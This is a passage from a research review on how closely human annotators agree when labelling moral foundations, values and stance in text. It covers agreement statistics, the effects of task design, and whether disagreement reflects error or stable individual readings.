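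| Topic | Label | Tweets where at least half saw it | Kappa | PABAK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| #MeToo | Harm | 433 | 0.35 | 0.77 |
| #MeToo | Authority | 415 | 0.19 | 0.67 |
| #MeToo | Fairness | 391 | 0.33 | 0.77 |
| #MeToo | Betrayal | 366 | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| #MeToo | Loyalty | 322 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Election | Purity | 409 | 0.19 | 0.76 |
| Election | Care | 398 | 0.32 | 0.80 |

Rarity cannot explain these gaps. In the #MeToo tweets, annotators agreed less on authority and betrayal than on harm, fairness and loyalty. They agreed even less on subversion, with a kappa of 0.17, although it was the second most common moral label in the set. Kappa and PABAK together imply that when one annotator marked subversion in a tweet, another agreed only about a third of the time. For loyalty in the Black Lives Matter tweets, the same calculation gives about two thirds.

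The coding guide may have contributed to this. It lists rebelling and betraying as signs of both betrayal and subversion, with betrayal directed at the in-group and subversion at an authority or one's own role. Many of the #MeToo tweets mention well-known people accused of sexual misconduct, and an annotator could reasonably label an attack on such a person as betrayal, subversion, or harm.

Authority is hard to label consistently only on some topics. In the Black Lives Matter tweets, its kappa was 0.54, higher than the 0.42 for care, which was slightly more common. Purity and degradation seem the most likely to be hard in general, because neither has a kappa above 0.28 on any topic. Degradation reached only 0.28 even in the #MeToo tweets, where it was the most common moral label.

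Purity was also the foundation that mattered least to the annotators. People who seldom think in terms of purity may be worse at spotting it in writing, but testing this would require a more politically mixed group.

### How selecting annotators can raise agreement

Trager, Ziabari and colleagues (2022) collected 16,123 comments for *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* from 12 Reddit forums on US politics, French politics and everyday life. They used a revised version of moral foundations theory that splits fairness into equality and proportionality (reward according to merit), and added a label for moral judgements that fit none of the foundations.

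The project began with 27 undergraduates, who trained for two months. Trager and colleagues then chose the best five to label most of the corpus, based on their commitment and how reliably they agreed with other annotators.

Selecting students this way can raise measured agreement even if nobody gets better at the task. Suppose that 18 of the 27 students mark authority only when a text mentions obedience or respect, while the other nine also mark it whenever a text mentions the police. If two students with the same habit agree on 90% of texts and two with different habits agree on 70%, a randomly chosen pair will agree on about 81%. Students from the larger group will agree most with everyone else on average, so the five selected will probably all come from that group and agree with each other on 90% of texts.

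Selecting for reliability is reasonable because it removes careless people, but it also removes careful people with an unusual reading. In the example, a verifier trained on the five students' labels would learn the narrower reading of authority, and nothing in the labels would show that a third of the original group read the texts differently. It is unclear how much the selection raised agreement in the real corpus. The policy is in some tension with the researchers' own warning, taken from Hoover and colleagues, that pushing for agreement can suppress natural variation.

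Agreement is much higher on some topics in *The Moral Foundations Weibo Corpus*, for which Cao, Hu and colleagues (2024) had three trained undergraduates label about 25,700 posts from the Chinese social media platform Weibo. Kappa was 0.92 for posts about protecting animals and 0.87 for those about volunteers, but 0.49 for those about a war film and 0.45 for those about people's livelihoods. PABAK ranged from 0.50 to 0.91. Cao and colleagues suggest that the topics with high kappas are more explicitly moral.

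The labeling procedure may affect agreement as much as the topics do. The three annotators discussed the posts on which they disagreed until they reached a consensus, and they decided to keep only the most significant labels for each post. Cao and colleagues do not make clear whether the kappas describe the labels from before or after these discussions. If they describe the later labels, they overstate how well three people agree when they work alone. There is reason to suspect this, because Hoover and colleagues' coders agreed far less about which foundation was dominant in a text than about which ones were present.

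### Moralizing and canceling

In *The Moralization Corpus*, Becker, Sommer and colleagues (2025) looked for passages that use a moral value to support a demand, such as a call to give up meat because animals suffer. A neutral report about research on child poverty would not count. They collected 11,503 short German passages containing at least one word from a list of morally loaded terms, and two annotators with a background in linguistics judged each one. Kappa was 0.71, which is high for this field.

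Even with that level of agreement, the first annotators missed many passages that experts considered moralizing. Three experts from the project later reread the test-set passages that the first round had classed as not moralizing and reclassified 278 of them as moralizing, about 40% of the moralizing passages in the final test set. The first annotators had mostly agreed with each other, but they had applied a narrower idea of moralizing than the experts did.

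The same difference appeared when five people independently judged 150 of the passages using identical written instructions. Two student assistants with a few months' experience found moralizing in 23% to 24% of the passages, while three experts with more than a year on the project averaged 38%. Language models from 2024 and 2025 labeled 59% as moralizing. At least four of the five people gave the same answer for 79% of the passages. The experts agreed with each other more than the students did, perhaps because they were more skilled or had spent longer discussing cases together.

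In *That is Unacceptable*, Lo, Araque and colleagues (2025) asked 57 students, activists and researchers about 2,094 YouTube comments on six celebrities who had been publicly condemned, or "canceled". Each person judged whether a comment attacked the celebrity, defended them or was neutral, then rated its acceptability from 1 to 4. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.501 for stance and 0.222 for acceptability.

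The same people answered both questions about the same comments, so the comparison is unusually direct evidence that readers agree more on what a text does than on whether they approve of it. It is still imperfect because one question had three categories and the other had a four-point scale.

Lo and colleagues also gave the annotators a questionnaire about their own moral foundations and sorted them into two groups. The groups gave the same average acceptability rating, but differed on comments about particular celebrities. The group that cared more about loyalty, authority and purity classed 21% of the comments on J.K. Rowling as attacks, compared with 13% for the other group. A reader's own morals may therefore affect even the supposedly descriptive judgement of whether a comment is an attack. However, each person saw only some of the comments, and with dozens of comparisons a few would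 look significant by chance.

### Three corpora on one measure

Skorski and Landowska calculated PABAK for the Twitter and Reddit corpora and for a third collection, in which 654 crowdworkers highlighted passages expressing a particular foundation in news articles. The researchers merged each virtue with its vice. For Reddit, they also merged the two parts of fairness with each other.

| Foundation | News | Twitter | Reddit |
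|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Fairness | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Authority | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Loyalty | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Purity | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.83 |

The crowdworkers agreed least on every foundation. They had less training than the students, but they also did a different task, in which overlooking a sentence in a long article counted as a disagreement.

Purity has the highest PABAK in the Reddit column mostly because it is rare. At least half of the annotators saw care in 2,032 comments, authority in 1,047, loyalty in 598 and purity in 323, and PABAK rises as these counts fall.

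The Twitter column has a different problem. If only 22.3% of tweets have even one purity label, pairs of annotators can disagree on at most about 15% of tweets on average, so PABAK cannot be below 0.70. The reported 0.58 therefore cannot be a simple average over tweets. Skorski and Landowska may have weighted every pair of annotators equally, however few tweets both had labeled. The table can therefore be used to compare the corpora roughly, but it is a poor basis for comparing the foundations.

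### Estimating a true label, and ranking models against people

Skorski and Landowska mainly wanted to find out how well language models detect moral foundations when human labels conflict. They used a version of Dawid-Skene, a statistical model that estimates the correct labels and the annotators' reliability together. The model assumes that each text has one true but unobserved label for each foundation. It also assumes that each annotator has one probability of marking a foundation when it is present and another when it is absent. The method looks for the true labels and error rates that best fit all the annotations, starting from a weak assumption that people are right more often than wrong.

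Suppose 20% of texts express care. Anna marks care in 80% of the texts that express it and 5% of those that don't. Ben and Chloe each mark it in 50% of the texts that express it and 10% of those that don't. Anna marks care in a particular text, and the other two do not.

Present: 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.040

Absent: 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.032

The probability that the text expresses care is 0.040 / (0.040 + 0.032), or about 55%. A majority vote would have given "absent", but Anna's better record outweighs the other two votes.

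Skorski and Landowska added one language model at a time as an extra annotator and estimated its error rates in the same way. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of present cases and the share of absent cases that an annotator gets right. On the Twitter corpus, people averaged between 67% and 75%, depending on the foundation, and three models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick) scored between 76% and 90%. Claude did better than at least 71% of the human annotators on every foundation and better than all of them on purity. The three models ranked near the middle, between the 42nd and 54th percentiles, at judging whether a tweet had any moral content. The Reddit percentiles are coarse because that data set has only six annotators.

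The models did well mainly because they missed fewer foundations. Averaged over the three corpora, people failed to mark a foundation in 52.7% of the cases where the method inferred that it was present, compared with 19.4% for the models. The models gave more false alarms, at 16.1% compared with 10.1% for people. For care on Twitter, the false alarm rate was 35.8% for Claude and 6.9% for people.

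Skorski and Landowska conclude that people systematically overlook moral content. They cite an expert who reviewed a selection of texts in which the models had found much more moral content than the annotators, and who agreed with the models' labels in most cases. In one example, a comment urging someone to report a stolen cat to the police, no annotator saw moral language, but Claude labeled it as expressing care, fairness and authority. Whether Claude is right depends on how strong a hint must be to count as expressing a value. Hoover and colleagues had told their annotators to be somewhat conservative so as not to inflate the frequency of any label, but the models' prompt contained no such instruction. Some of the annotators' apparent misses on Twitter may therefore be the result of following the guide.

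Skorski and Landowska judged the models by a standard that the models' own annotations also helped to set. The news corpus has 73,001 human annotations for 54,867 passages, so most passages have only one. When a language model is added as an annotator, it has half of the votes on those passages.

A deeper problem is that estimating error rates assumes each text has a single true label. An annotator who consistently sees authority where most colleagues do not will get a high estimated error rate, whether they are careless or have a defensible reading of the text. Ren and colleagues instead trained a model to predict each annotator's own labels, so that it would learn such readings rather than count them as errors.

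## How closely do annotators agree on stance, and how does the design of the task matter?

Annotators tend to agree more on stance than on values or moral foundations, with kappas between about 0.5 and 0.8 in most corpora. Stance seems easier to label because annotators usually choose among only three or four options, but agreement also depends on how researchers choose the texts and set up the task.

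### Agreement in stance corpora

Much of this research follows a 2016 competition called SemEval. *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets* (Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko, 2016) describes the competition's data, for which crowdworkers decided whether a tweet's author was for or against a target such as atheism or Hillary Clinton, or neither. Conforti, Berndt and colleagues (2020) instead hired ten finance specialists to label tweets about company mergers for *Will-They-Won't-They*. *AraStance* (Alhindi, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2021) labels Arabic articles by whether they agree with a claim, disagree with it, only discuss it or are unrelated to it.

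Two corpora from 2026 again use the labels "for", "against" and "none". *Mawqif-XT* (Albalawi, Albadi and colleagues, 2026) uses Arabic tweets about women driving, electric cars and a three-term school year. *A Longitudinal, Multinational, and Multilingual Corpus of News Coverage* (Mohanty, Sabadyn and colleagues, 2026) uses sentences from news reports on the Russo-Ukrainian war.

| Study | Texts | Annotators per text | Measure | Result |
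|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mohammad and colleagues | Tweets on five targets | At least 8 | Share choosing the most common label | 73.1% |
| Conforti and colleagues | 51,284 tweets on mergers | 2 to 6 | Mean Cohen's kappa | 0.67 |
| Alhindi and colleagues | 4,063 pairs of a claim and an article | 2, with a third for disputes | Fleiss' kappa | 0.67 |
| Albalawi and colleagues | 996 tweets on three targets | 3 | Fleiss' kappa | 0.564 |
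| Mohanty and colleagues | 150 news sentences in context | 2 | Cohen's kappa | 0.77 |

The SemEval measure, the share of annotators who choose the most common label, is more lenient than counting matching pairs. If six of eight annotators choose "against" and two choose "neither", the share is 75%, but only 57% of the possible pairs match. Mohammad and colleagues also removed the 28% of tweets on which fewer than 60% of annotators agreed, which raised the figure from 73.1% to 81.85%. The published set therefore contains mostly the clearer tweets.

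Agreement can vary a lot by topic even within one corpus. In *Mawqif-XT*, kappa was 0.711 for the school year but 0.479 for both women driving and electric cars. The mix of labels doesn't explain the higher figure, because 70% of the school-year tweets were "against", and such an uneven mix usually lowers kappa.

### Where the disagreements lie

All three annotators chose the same label for 63% of the *Mawqif-XT* tweets. About 66% of the disagreements were between "none" and either support or opposition, although "none" was the final label for only 13% of the tweets. Disagreements between support and opposition were less common, but the published percentages imply that they occurred in at least 125 of the 996 tweets. When two annotators both saw a stance, they agreed on its direction close to 90% of the time.

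Annotators disagree over the middle label in other datasets too. The finance specialists most often disagreed over whether a tweet supported the rumour of a merger or merely commented on it. In *AraStance*, one annotator thought an article about the economic damage from a rotten-meat scandal agreed with the claim that Brazilian meat was rotten, while the other two thought it only discussed the claim. In *Beyond Polarization* (2026), four graduate students labelled 40 statements as opposing, neutral or supporting. Kappa was 0.397 when every disagreement counted equally, but alpha was 0.558 when disagreements between opposite labels counted more than those between neighbouring ones.

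These two kinds of dispute affect a verifier differently. Suppose two annotators judge whether answers support honesty. One says yes to even slight support, and the other requires a clear endorsement. They disagree about the weak cases but would rank the answers the same way, so a verifier can reasonably give those cases a middling score.

If two annotators disagree about whether an answer supports or opposes a value, one would reward the answer and the other would penalise it. Scoring support as +1 and opposition as −1 gives an average of 0, the same as for an answer that both consider neutral, so the average hides their disagreement.

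In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), annotators agreed 66% of the time on whether a text was stigmatising, and they seem to have applied different thresholds. Disputes over "none" can sometimes be about the topic instead, because Albalawi and colleagues also use that label for tweets that are irrelevant to the target. In the SemEval data, annotators marked fewer than 1% of tweets as neutral, and the researchers merged these with the tweets that gave no clue about stance.

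The evidence of the same pattern for values is weaker. Sorensen and colleagues also had annotators check whether an AI system had correctly labelled each value as supporting or opposing the action. Kappa was 0.345, compared with 0.073 for whether a value was relevant, although the skew in the relevance labels probably explains part of the gap.

### Naming the target

Two corpora usually differ in their texts, languages and annotators as well as their task design, so comparing them rarely shows the effect of any one design choice. Controlled comparisons keep the texts the same and change the task. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, reanalysed 44,900 human ratings of 3,000 tweets, collected with five versions of a task on offensive language and hate speech. The share of tweets given each label had a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points across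 the versions. For language models given 12 versions, the standard deviation was nearly 6 points.

Mohanty and colleagues accepted a stance towards any entity and found higher agreement than Albalawi and colleagues, who named the target. This is surprising, because naming a target ought to raise agreement by sparing annotators from working out what the text is about. But the comparison doesn't show that naming a target lowers agreement. News sentences may be clearer than tweets, and when no target is named, two annotators who both answer "against" may have different entities in mind.

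The SemEval data allow a better comparison because the same crowdworkers answered both questions. They matched the most common answer 73.1% of the time when judging stance towards the named target, but 66.2% of the time when deciding whether the tweet's opinion was about that target, something else or nothing. People can agree that a tweet praising one of Donald Trump's rivals is against Trump but disagree on whether its opinion is about Trump or the rival.

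Even when the target is named, annotators agree poorly if the question requires too much guesswork. In *From Argumentation to Deliberation* (Plenz, Heinisch and colleagues, 2025), three experts read arguments about banning hunting. Alpha was 0.60 when they judged an argument's stance towards a named concept, such as poaching, but 0.03 when they judged whether the people making two opposing arguments would agree about the concept.

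### Showing the author as well as the text

*ConStance* (Joseph, Friedland and colleagues, 2017) tested how background information affects stance labels. Annotators judged whether the writer of each of 562 tweets supported Donald Trump or Hillary Clinton. Some saw only the tweet, while others also saw the writer's profile, earlier tweets or registered party. At least three people labelled each tweet under each of six conditions.

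On average, 84% of annotators chose the majority label when they saw the tweet alone, and 88% did so when they also saw the author's party or earlier political tweets. But the six majority labels were identical for only 43% of the tweets. Some mismatches would occur even if the extra information had no effect, because the majority label among three people can easily change.

An annotator who knows the author's party may label the stance they expect from that party rather than the one in the text. If the aim is to measure what a text expresses, the higher agreement would then be misleading. This is less of a problem for Joseph and colleagues, who wanted to know the author's views, although they also warn that strong context can outweigh other signals.

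### The number of labels

Some of the highest agreement figures for stance come from studies with no neutral option. Kappa was 0.89 in *Detecting Stance in Tweets* (2022), where annotators could choose only positive or negative, and 0.96 in *Stance Detection on Tweets* (2018), for tweets in favour of or against Turkish sports clubs. The 2018 paper attributes its high agreement to the subject, which is plausible because sports fans usually make their allegiances clear. Neither study tried adding a neutral label, so we can't tell how much leaving it out raised agreement.

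Merging labels after annotation shows how the number of labels affects agreement when the underlying answers stay the same. In *SQuARe* (2023), annotators labeled each question as one of five kinds of sensitive question, "non-sensitive" or "cannot decide", with an alpha of 0.45. Treating the five sensitive kinds as one label raised the share of questions with full agreement to 63.6%.

Merging stance labels can never lower raw agreement, but it can lower kappa. Suppose two annotators label 100 texts. They agree that 45 support a policy and 45 oppose it. On the other ten, one says "support" and the other says "neutral", and each annotator says "neutral" five times. Kappa is 0.82. Merging "neutral" with "oppose" leaves raw agreement at 90% but lowers kappa to 0.80.

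Merging "support" and "oppose" into "has a stance" leaves raw agreement at 90% but lowers kappa to −0.05, because the annotators never agreed that a text was neutral. Kappa for three-way stance can therefore be good even when annotators completely disagree about which texts have no stance.

The question annotators are asked can affect agreement as much as the number of answer options. In *Taking a SEAT*, Dobrinoiu, Marcu and colleagues (2025) had five people label 50 comments from a Dutch survey on energy policy. Kappa was 0.51 for topic, 0.17 for sentiment on a five-point scale and 0.01 for Schwartz values in 20 groups. The sample is small, but differences between annotators or texts cannot explain this gap, because the same people labeled the same comments each time.

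Disagreement on one question can also carry over to the next. In *Surfacing the Unsaid* (2026), three experts labelled the emotional stance of Chinese texts. Their agreement on stance had an alpha of 0.52, and they agreed less on the writer's intent and specific emotion. On texts where they had agreed about stance, kappa rose to 0.79 for intent and 0.67 for emotion, though those texts were probably also clearer.

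### One label or several

Forcing people to choose one answer can make compatible readings look like disagreement. In *Learning to Ask Good Questions* (2018), experts marked which clarifying questions were valid replies to a technical post and which one was best. Kappa was 0.15 for the best question and 0.58 for validity. It reached 0.87 when one expert's best question only had to be among those the other considered valid. This last test is easier to pass if experts mark many questions valid, but the result suggests that they mostly disagreed about how to rank the valid questions. The forced choice of one value for each Russian text, described earlier, may have had the same effect.

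How researchers present the options matters too. *On Crowdsourcing Task Design for Discourse Relation Annotation* (Yung and Demberg, 2024) repeated an earlier project in which crowdworkers identified the unstated link between two passages, such as cause or contrast. Workers originally typed a linking word and then chose among a few more precise ones. In the new version, they picked from a list of 28.

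The most common label made up 51% of answers on average when people typed them, but 40% when they used the list, which prompted them to notice rarer links. Workers who had labelled the same passages both ways showed a similar shift, so the difference wasn't just due to having different workers.

The top labels from the two versions matched for 42.5% of the passages. This rose to 70.8% when any label with more than 20% of the answers could count as a match. Yung and Demberg conclude that the version with higher agreement did not necessarily produce better data, though they admit it is hard to tell a rare but valid reading from a mistake.

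Some projects let annotators record more than one reading. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues asked a separate yes/no question about each value. In *SCRum-9* (2025), annotators who were not confident about a stance had to give a second choice.

### Texts made or selected to be clear

Agreement on values was highest for advice written by GPT-4o, and stance researchers also sometimes use texts written to order. Alhindi and colleagues describe an earlier Arabic data set in which crowdworkers rewrote headlines to either agree with or contradict the originals. Only 63 of its 2,652 training pairs belong to neither group. By contrast, about 10% of the pairs in *AraStance*, which uses real claims and articles, have the troublesome "discuss" label.

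Conforti and colleagues likewise report slightly more disagreement between "unrelated" and "comment" than in data sets whose unrelated pairs came from random matching. Random matching can pair an article about football with a claim about vaccines, which is easy to label as unrelated, but a tweet about one of the merging companies may or may not concern the merger. Texts made to fit a label are therefore probably easier to annotate, but these comparisons are all between data sets, and none of the studies had the same annotators label both kinds of text.

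Selection can also produce high agreement on natural texts. *Zero-shot Tweet-Level Stance Detection Enhanced by External Knowledge and Reflective Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) required a kappa of at least 0.9 on every topic, discarded texts that were too simple to judge and left irrelevant texts out of the calculation. Because high agreement was required, it isn't evidence of how well people usually agree.

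Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Stance Detection in the Wild*, report a kappa of 0.82 for Chinese social media posts (0.85 for posts about one target and 0.78 for posts about several). But their eight annotators checked labels that language models had already assigned, and people who see the same suggested label are likely to agree more than people who label without one.

### Experts and crowdworkers

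*A Richly Annotated Corpus for Different Tasks in Automated Fact-Checking* (2019) reports a kappa of about 0.7 for stance agreement among experts and also among crowdworkers. But the expert figure compares two individuals, while the crowd figure compares the combined labels of two groups, so individual crowdworkers probably agreed less. In *Understanding and Analyzing Inappropriately Targeting Language in Online Discourse* (2025), where experts and crowdworkers labeled the same comments, pairs of crowdworkers agreed less than pairs of experts.

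Conforti and colleagues also argue that experts give better labels. An additional expert agreed with their final labels at a kappa of 0.88, which they contrast with raw agreement of 64% to 80% in crowdsourced data sets. But the final labels mostly came from a majority vote, which removes some individual quirks, and the crowdworkers had read different tweets from the experts. The fairer figure for agreement between two finance specialists is a kappa of 0.67.

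Experts also disagree often. Four annotators with clinical and academic experience of stuttering labelled 645 posts for *StutterStigma-TR* (2026), a Turkish data set on stigma. All four agreed on 66% of the posts, and their kappa was 0.66.

### Discussion before the final labels

Annotators can usually settle on a label by discussing a dispute, but they won't necessarily agree on the next text. In a pilot, the *AraStance* annotators labelled 315 pairs independently and were unanimous on 70%. They then discussed their disagreements and refined the definition of the "discuss" label. Kappa for the later labels was 0.67. If the labels were as common in the pilot as in the finished corpus, the pilot counts also imply a kappa of about 0.67, so there is little sign that the discussion improved agreement on new texts.

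The mental health stigma project hints that working together can have a larger effect. Its three experienced annotators agreed fairly well in one round, scoring 0.62 on AC1, a chance-corrected measure of agreement. When a newcomer later joined two of them, the newcomer's agreement with each was only 0.08 and 0.11. One newcomer is too few to show why. The newcomer may have been worse at the task, or the others may have developed shared habits that the written instructions did not convey.

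## Is the disagreement error, or do readers differ in stable ways?

The newcomer to the stigma project may have made mistakes or may have read the texts differently. Researchers disagree about which explanation fits annotators in general. Most machine learning research has assumed that each text has one correct label and that any other label is an error. The alternative, perspectivism, holds that a text can have several defensible labels because readers bring different experiences and ideas to it. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) argues for the word "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the competing views can't all hold.

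### What each account predicts

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, write the two accounts as versions of one formula. On the error account, the label that annotator i gives to text j on occasion t depends on

μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

Here μⱼ is the correct label, βⱼ is the difficulty of the text, ρᵢ is the annotator's general tendency, such as strictness, and σᵢⱼₜ is a momentary lapse. Perspectivists replace μⱼ with μⱼ + δᵢⱼ, where δᵢⱼ is the difference between the annotator's stable reading of the text and the common one.

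If momentary lapses cause most disagreement, annotators who label a text twice should contradict themselves about as often as they contradict each other. They should also correct their labels on review, and no model should be able to learn which annotator will choose which label. If perspectivism is right, annotators should mostly repeat their labels and stand by them, and a model should be able to learn each annotator's patterns.

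Errors can be stable too. Chew and colleagues imagine an annotator who finds sarcasm offensive but regularly fails to notice it. That person will label "Whatever you say, boss" as inoffensive every time, and so will someone who notices the sarcasm and doesn't mind it. Their repeat labels would be the same, so to tell them apart, someone would have to point out the sarcasm and ask again.

### Asking the same person twice

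Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, introduced a method for separating inconsistency from stable opinion. They define a person's primary label as the one that person would give most often if they labelled the same item many times without remembering earlier answers. Suppose someone departs from their primary label with probability p on a yes/no question. Two of their labels match if both are primary, with probability (1 − p)², or if both are departures, with probability p². The rate of self-contradiction is therefore

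r = 2p(1 − p)

which gives

p = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

Gordon and colleagues applied this to a collection of 1.8 million online comments that annotators had judged toxic or not, with 100,696 repeat labels. On comments that 55% to 60% of annotators called toxic, people contradicted themselves 29% of the time, so p is about 0.18. If 60% of people call a comment toxic, two different people will disagree about it 48% of the time. People therefore contradicted themselves on these comments much less often than they disagreed with each other.

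Correcting for inconsistency also changes the split only modestly. If a share s of people have "toxic" as their primary label, and each person gives the other label with probability p, the observed share is s(1 − p) + (1 − s)p. Setting this to 0.60 gives s = 0.65, so a 60–40 split becomes roughly 65–35. In another data set of labels for adult content in web pages, about 21% of labels differed from the most common one, and removing the estimated inconsistency barely changed that figure.

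These estimates have two weaknesses. Annotators who remember their first answer will look more consistent than they are. Also, a departure from the primary label is not necessarily a mistake. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a person may be attending to a different part of the text the second time and might accept either answer. For example, someone could reasonably see care for others in the solar storm post on one reading and humility on the next.

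*Consistency is Key* (2023) reviewed research on language processing and found that few studies report how well annotators agree with themselves when they label the same text again. The value and moral foundations data described so far also seem to lack these figures. The best recent evidence on a moral task comes from choices rather than texts. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked 404 people to decide which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Participants completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six of the choices appeared twice in every session, with the details reordered to make the choices harder to remember.

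On average, people departed from their own usual choice in 6% to 20% of answers, depending on the pair of patients. At 20%, two answers from the same person would differ perhaps a third of the time. People were most consistent when one patient was better on seven of the eight features, and less consistent when the advantages were more evenly divided. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), a smaller study of the same kind of decision, found that over 99% of answers to the easy cases agreed. On the controversial ones, individual consistency ranged from 100% down to 50%, the level expected from random choice. So some of the cases that divide people also leave individuals undecided, which we wouldn't expect if everyone had a settled reading.

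*Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) compared one expert's readings of three Sumerian myths, made months apart. In each reading, the expert divided the myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven labels for its function in the story. The divisions stayed much the same, but the labels changed in every myth. Both readings went through similar sequences of functions, offset by one step. A study of one reader can't establish how common this is, but it shows that a careful person's interpretation can shift in an orderly way.

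Annotators' scores can also converge over time. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators rescored 250 texts for subjectivity. Their new scores correlated at 0.678 with each other, but only at 0.579 and 0.419 with their own earlier scores. They may have come to understand the task the same way. The researchers also seem to have chosen many of these texts because the first scores were far apart, which would make agreement in the first round look lower than it was.

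### Fatigue and other temporary states

Keswani and colleagues found that about half of their participants relied on fewer of the patients' features as the sessions went on. Participants may have grown tired, since concentrating on one feature takes less effort, or they may have worked out what mattered to them. The researchers concede that it's impossible to tell which from the choices alone. A developer would want to ignore changes caused by fatigue but keep those that reflect clearer priorities.

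Annotators' temporary states can shift labels in a consistent direction, although they are usually treated as random error. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that annotators under prolonged strain may come to favour responses that offer immediate comfort. If 20% of labels come from strained annotators, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting response, the overall share of labels favouring that response rises by 3 points (0.20 × 15). Hiring more annotators under the same conditions won't remove this shift. The argument is sound given its assumptions, but the paper has no direct evidence that strain affects labels in this way, and most of the evidence it cites on working conditions comes from content moderation.

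Their hypothesis exposes a limitation of repeat labelling. An annotator who is exhausted in both sessions may give the same answer twice, and the method would count that answer as a stable opinion.

### Do annotators stand by their labels?

*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) tested this on natural language inference, a task in which annotators decide whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences and wrote a short explanation for each label. At least a month later, the same four people judged whether each of the 1,933 explanations made sense for its label, without being told who had written it.

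| Labels kept | Share of explanations kept | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.35 |
| Those their own author accepted | 88.6% | 0.50 |
| Those at least two of the other three accepted | 82.8% | 0.69 |

Annotators rejected about one in nine of their own explanations, so there were real errors. Removing them raised agreement noticeably, but most of the disagreement remained. The sentence pairs were unusually contentious because the researchers drew them from a set on which earlier annotators had disagreed.

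Annotators can also accept an explanation for a label they would not choose themselves. One item paired the statement that a newspaper price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents apiece with the statement that they can cost as much as $5. An annotator labelled this a contradiction and later rejected their own explanation, but two other annotators accepted it. If Weber-Genzel and colleagues had relied on the other annotators' verdicts, they would have kept a label that its own annotator considered wrong.

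Chew and colleagues reanalysed these judgements to test whether annotators share one standard. They reasoned that if so, whether a judge accepts an explanation should depend mostly on the sentence pair; otherwise, it should depend on who is judging and who wrote the explanation. On the scale of their statistical model, the variance was 0.94 between sentence pairs, 1.16 between judges, and 0.23 between combinations of author and judge.

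They conclude that individual standards describe the task better than a single truth does. The evidence for this is weaker than it first appears, because the large variance between judges mostly reflects how strict they are in accepting explanations. The variance between combinations of author and judge is better evidence that people read differently, but it is about a quarter of the variance between sentence pairs. In four of the 16 combinations, people also judged their own explanations, which they may have treated more generously.

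### Can a model learn an annotator's pattern?

Ren and colleagues tested the third prediction on the Twitter moral foundations corpus. Their classifier builds on BERT, a 2018 language model that converts a text into a list of numbers. The ordinary version uses these numbers to predict whether a tweet expresses the virtue, the vice or neither, and makes the same prediction for every annotator.

Ren and colleagues then added an annotator layer in two forms. The simple form has three adjustments per annotator, one for each possible answer, so it can learn that someone rarely marks harm but not which tweets they do mark. The full form gives each annotator a separate set of weights on 256 features of the text, so it can learn that someone marks harm mainly in certain kinds of tweet. The team tested both forms, and the model without the layer, on tweets held out of training.

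| Foundation | No annotator layer (F1) | Simple layer (F1) | Full layer (F1) | Gain from full layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purity | 56.3 | 62.7 | 72.9 | 16.6 |
| Authority | 57.3 | 64.6 | 71.3 | 14.0 |
| Loyalty | 62.1 | 64.3 | 70.0 | 7.9 |
| Care | 67.4 | 70.2 | 75.1 | 7.7 |
| Fairness | 69.7 | 71.1 | 74.9 | 5.2 |
| Average | 62.6 | 66.8 | 72.8 | 10.2 |

The gains from knowing who labelled each tweet were largest for purity and authority, two of the moral foundations on which annotators agreed least. If the disagreement were purely random, knowing the annotator would not help, so at least part of it is systematic.

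Some of the pattern comes from people using labels at different rates. When Ren and colleagues replaced the learned adjustments in the simple layer with each annotator's relative label frequencies, the model performed about as well. The rest depends on the particular label. For example, two annotators who had read similar tweets both favoured harm over care, but one was reluctant to apply the fairness label and the other applied it readily, so a single scale from strict to lenient can't describe how they differ.

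The full layer did much worse than the ordinary classifier at predicting aggregated labels. This is only weak evidence against modelling individuals, because the test favoured the ordinary classifier. To get one answer per tweet from the full layer, Ren and colleagues averaged its predictions for all 23 annotators, including those who had never labelled a tweet on that topic. For this comparison, they had also trained the ordinary classifier directly on aggregated labels. A fairer test would average the predictions only for annotators who had worked on the topic.

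Individual patterns are sometimes too weak to be useful. Homayounirad and colleagues trained models to predict which values each of four annotators would see in an argument, then flagged the argument as disputed if the predictions differed. Their best version had an F1 score of 0.36, below the 0.51 from random guessing. The annotators may still have had stable patterns that the models failed to learn, since most labels in this data set are "absent" and a mistake about any one annotator can produce a false dispute.

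### Why a predictable reading can still be wrong

Ren and colleagues conclude that disagreement is a learnable feature and not noise. Their results support this for part of the disagreement, but learnable disagreement can still be error. An annotator who has confused the definitions of betrayal and subversion will swap the two labels every time, and a model can learn the swap. An annotator who marks everything "absent" to finish early is even easier to predict.

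Chew and colleagues give the same warning about their own diagnostic. Two annotators may agree because they share a crude shortcut or had the same training, and a consistent divide between two groups may separate experts from novices. In the Twitter corpus, an annotator's identity may partly indicate their team's habits.

To show that an unusual reading is defensible, researchers need to know the annotator's reasons for it. They can then check whether the annotator can point to support in the text, whether the reading fits the written definition, and whether other people accept it after hearing the explanation. Researchers can make these checks with the explanations that Weber-Genzel and colleagues collected, but not with labels alone.

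### Readers' own values and politics

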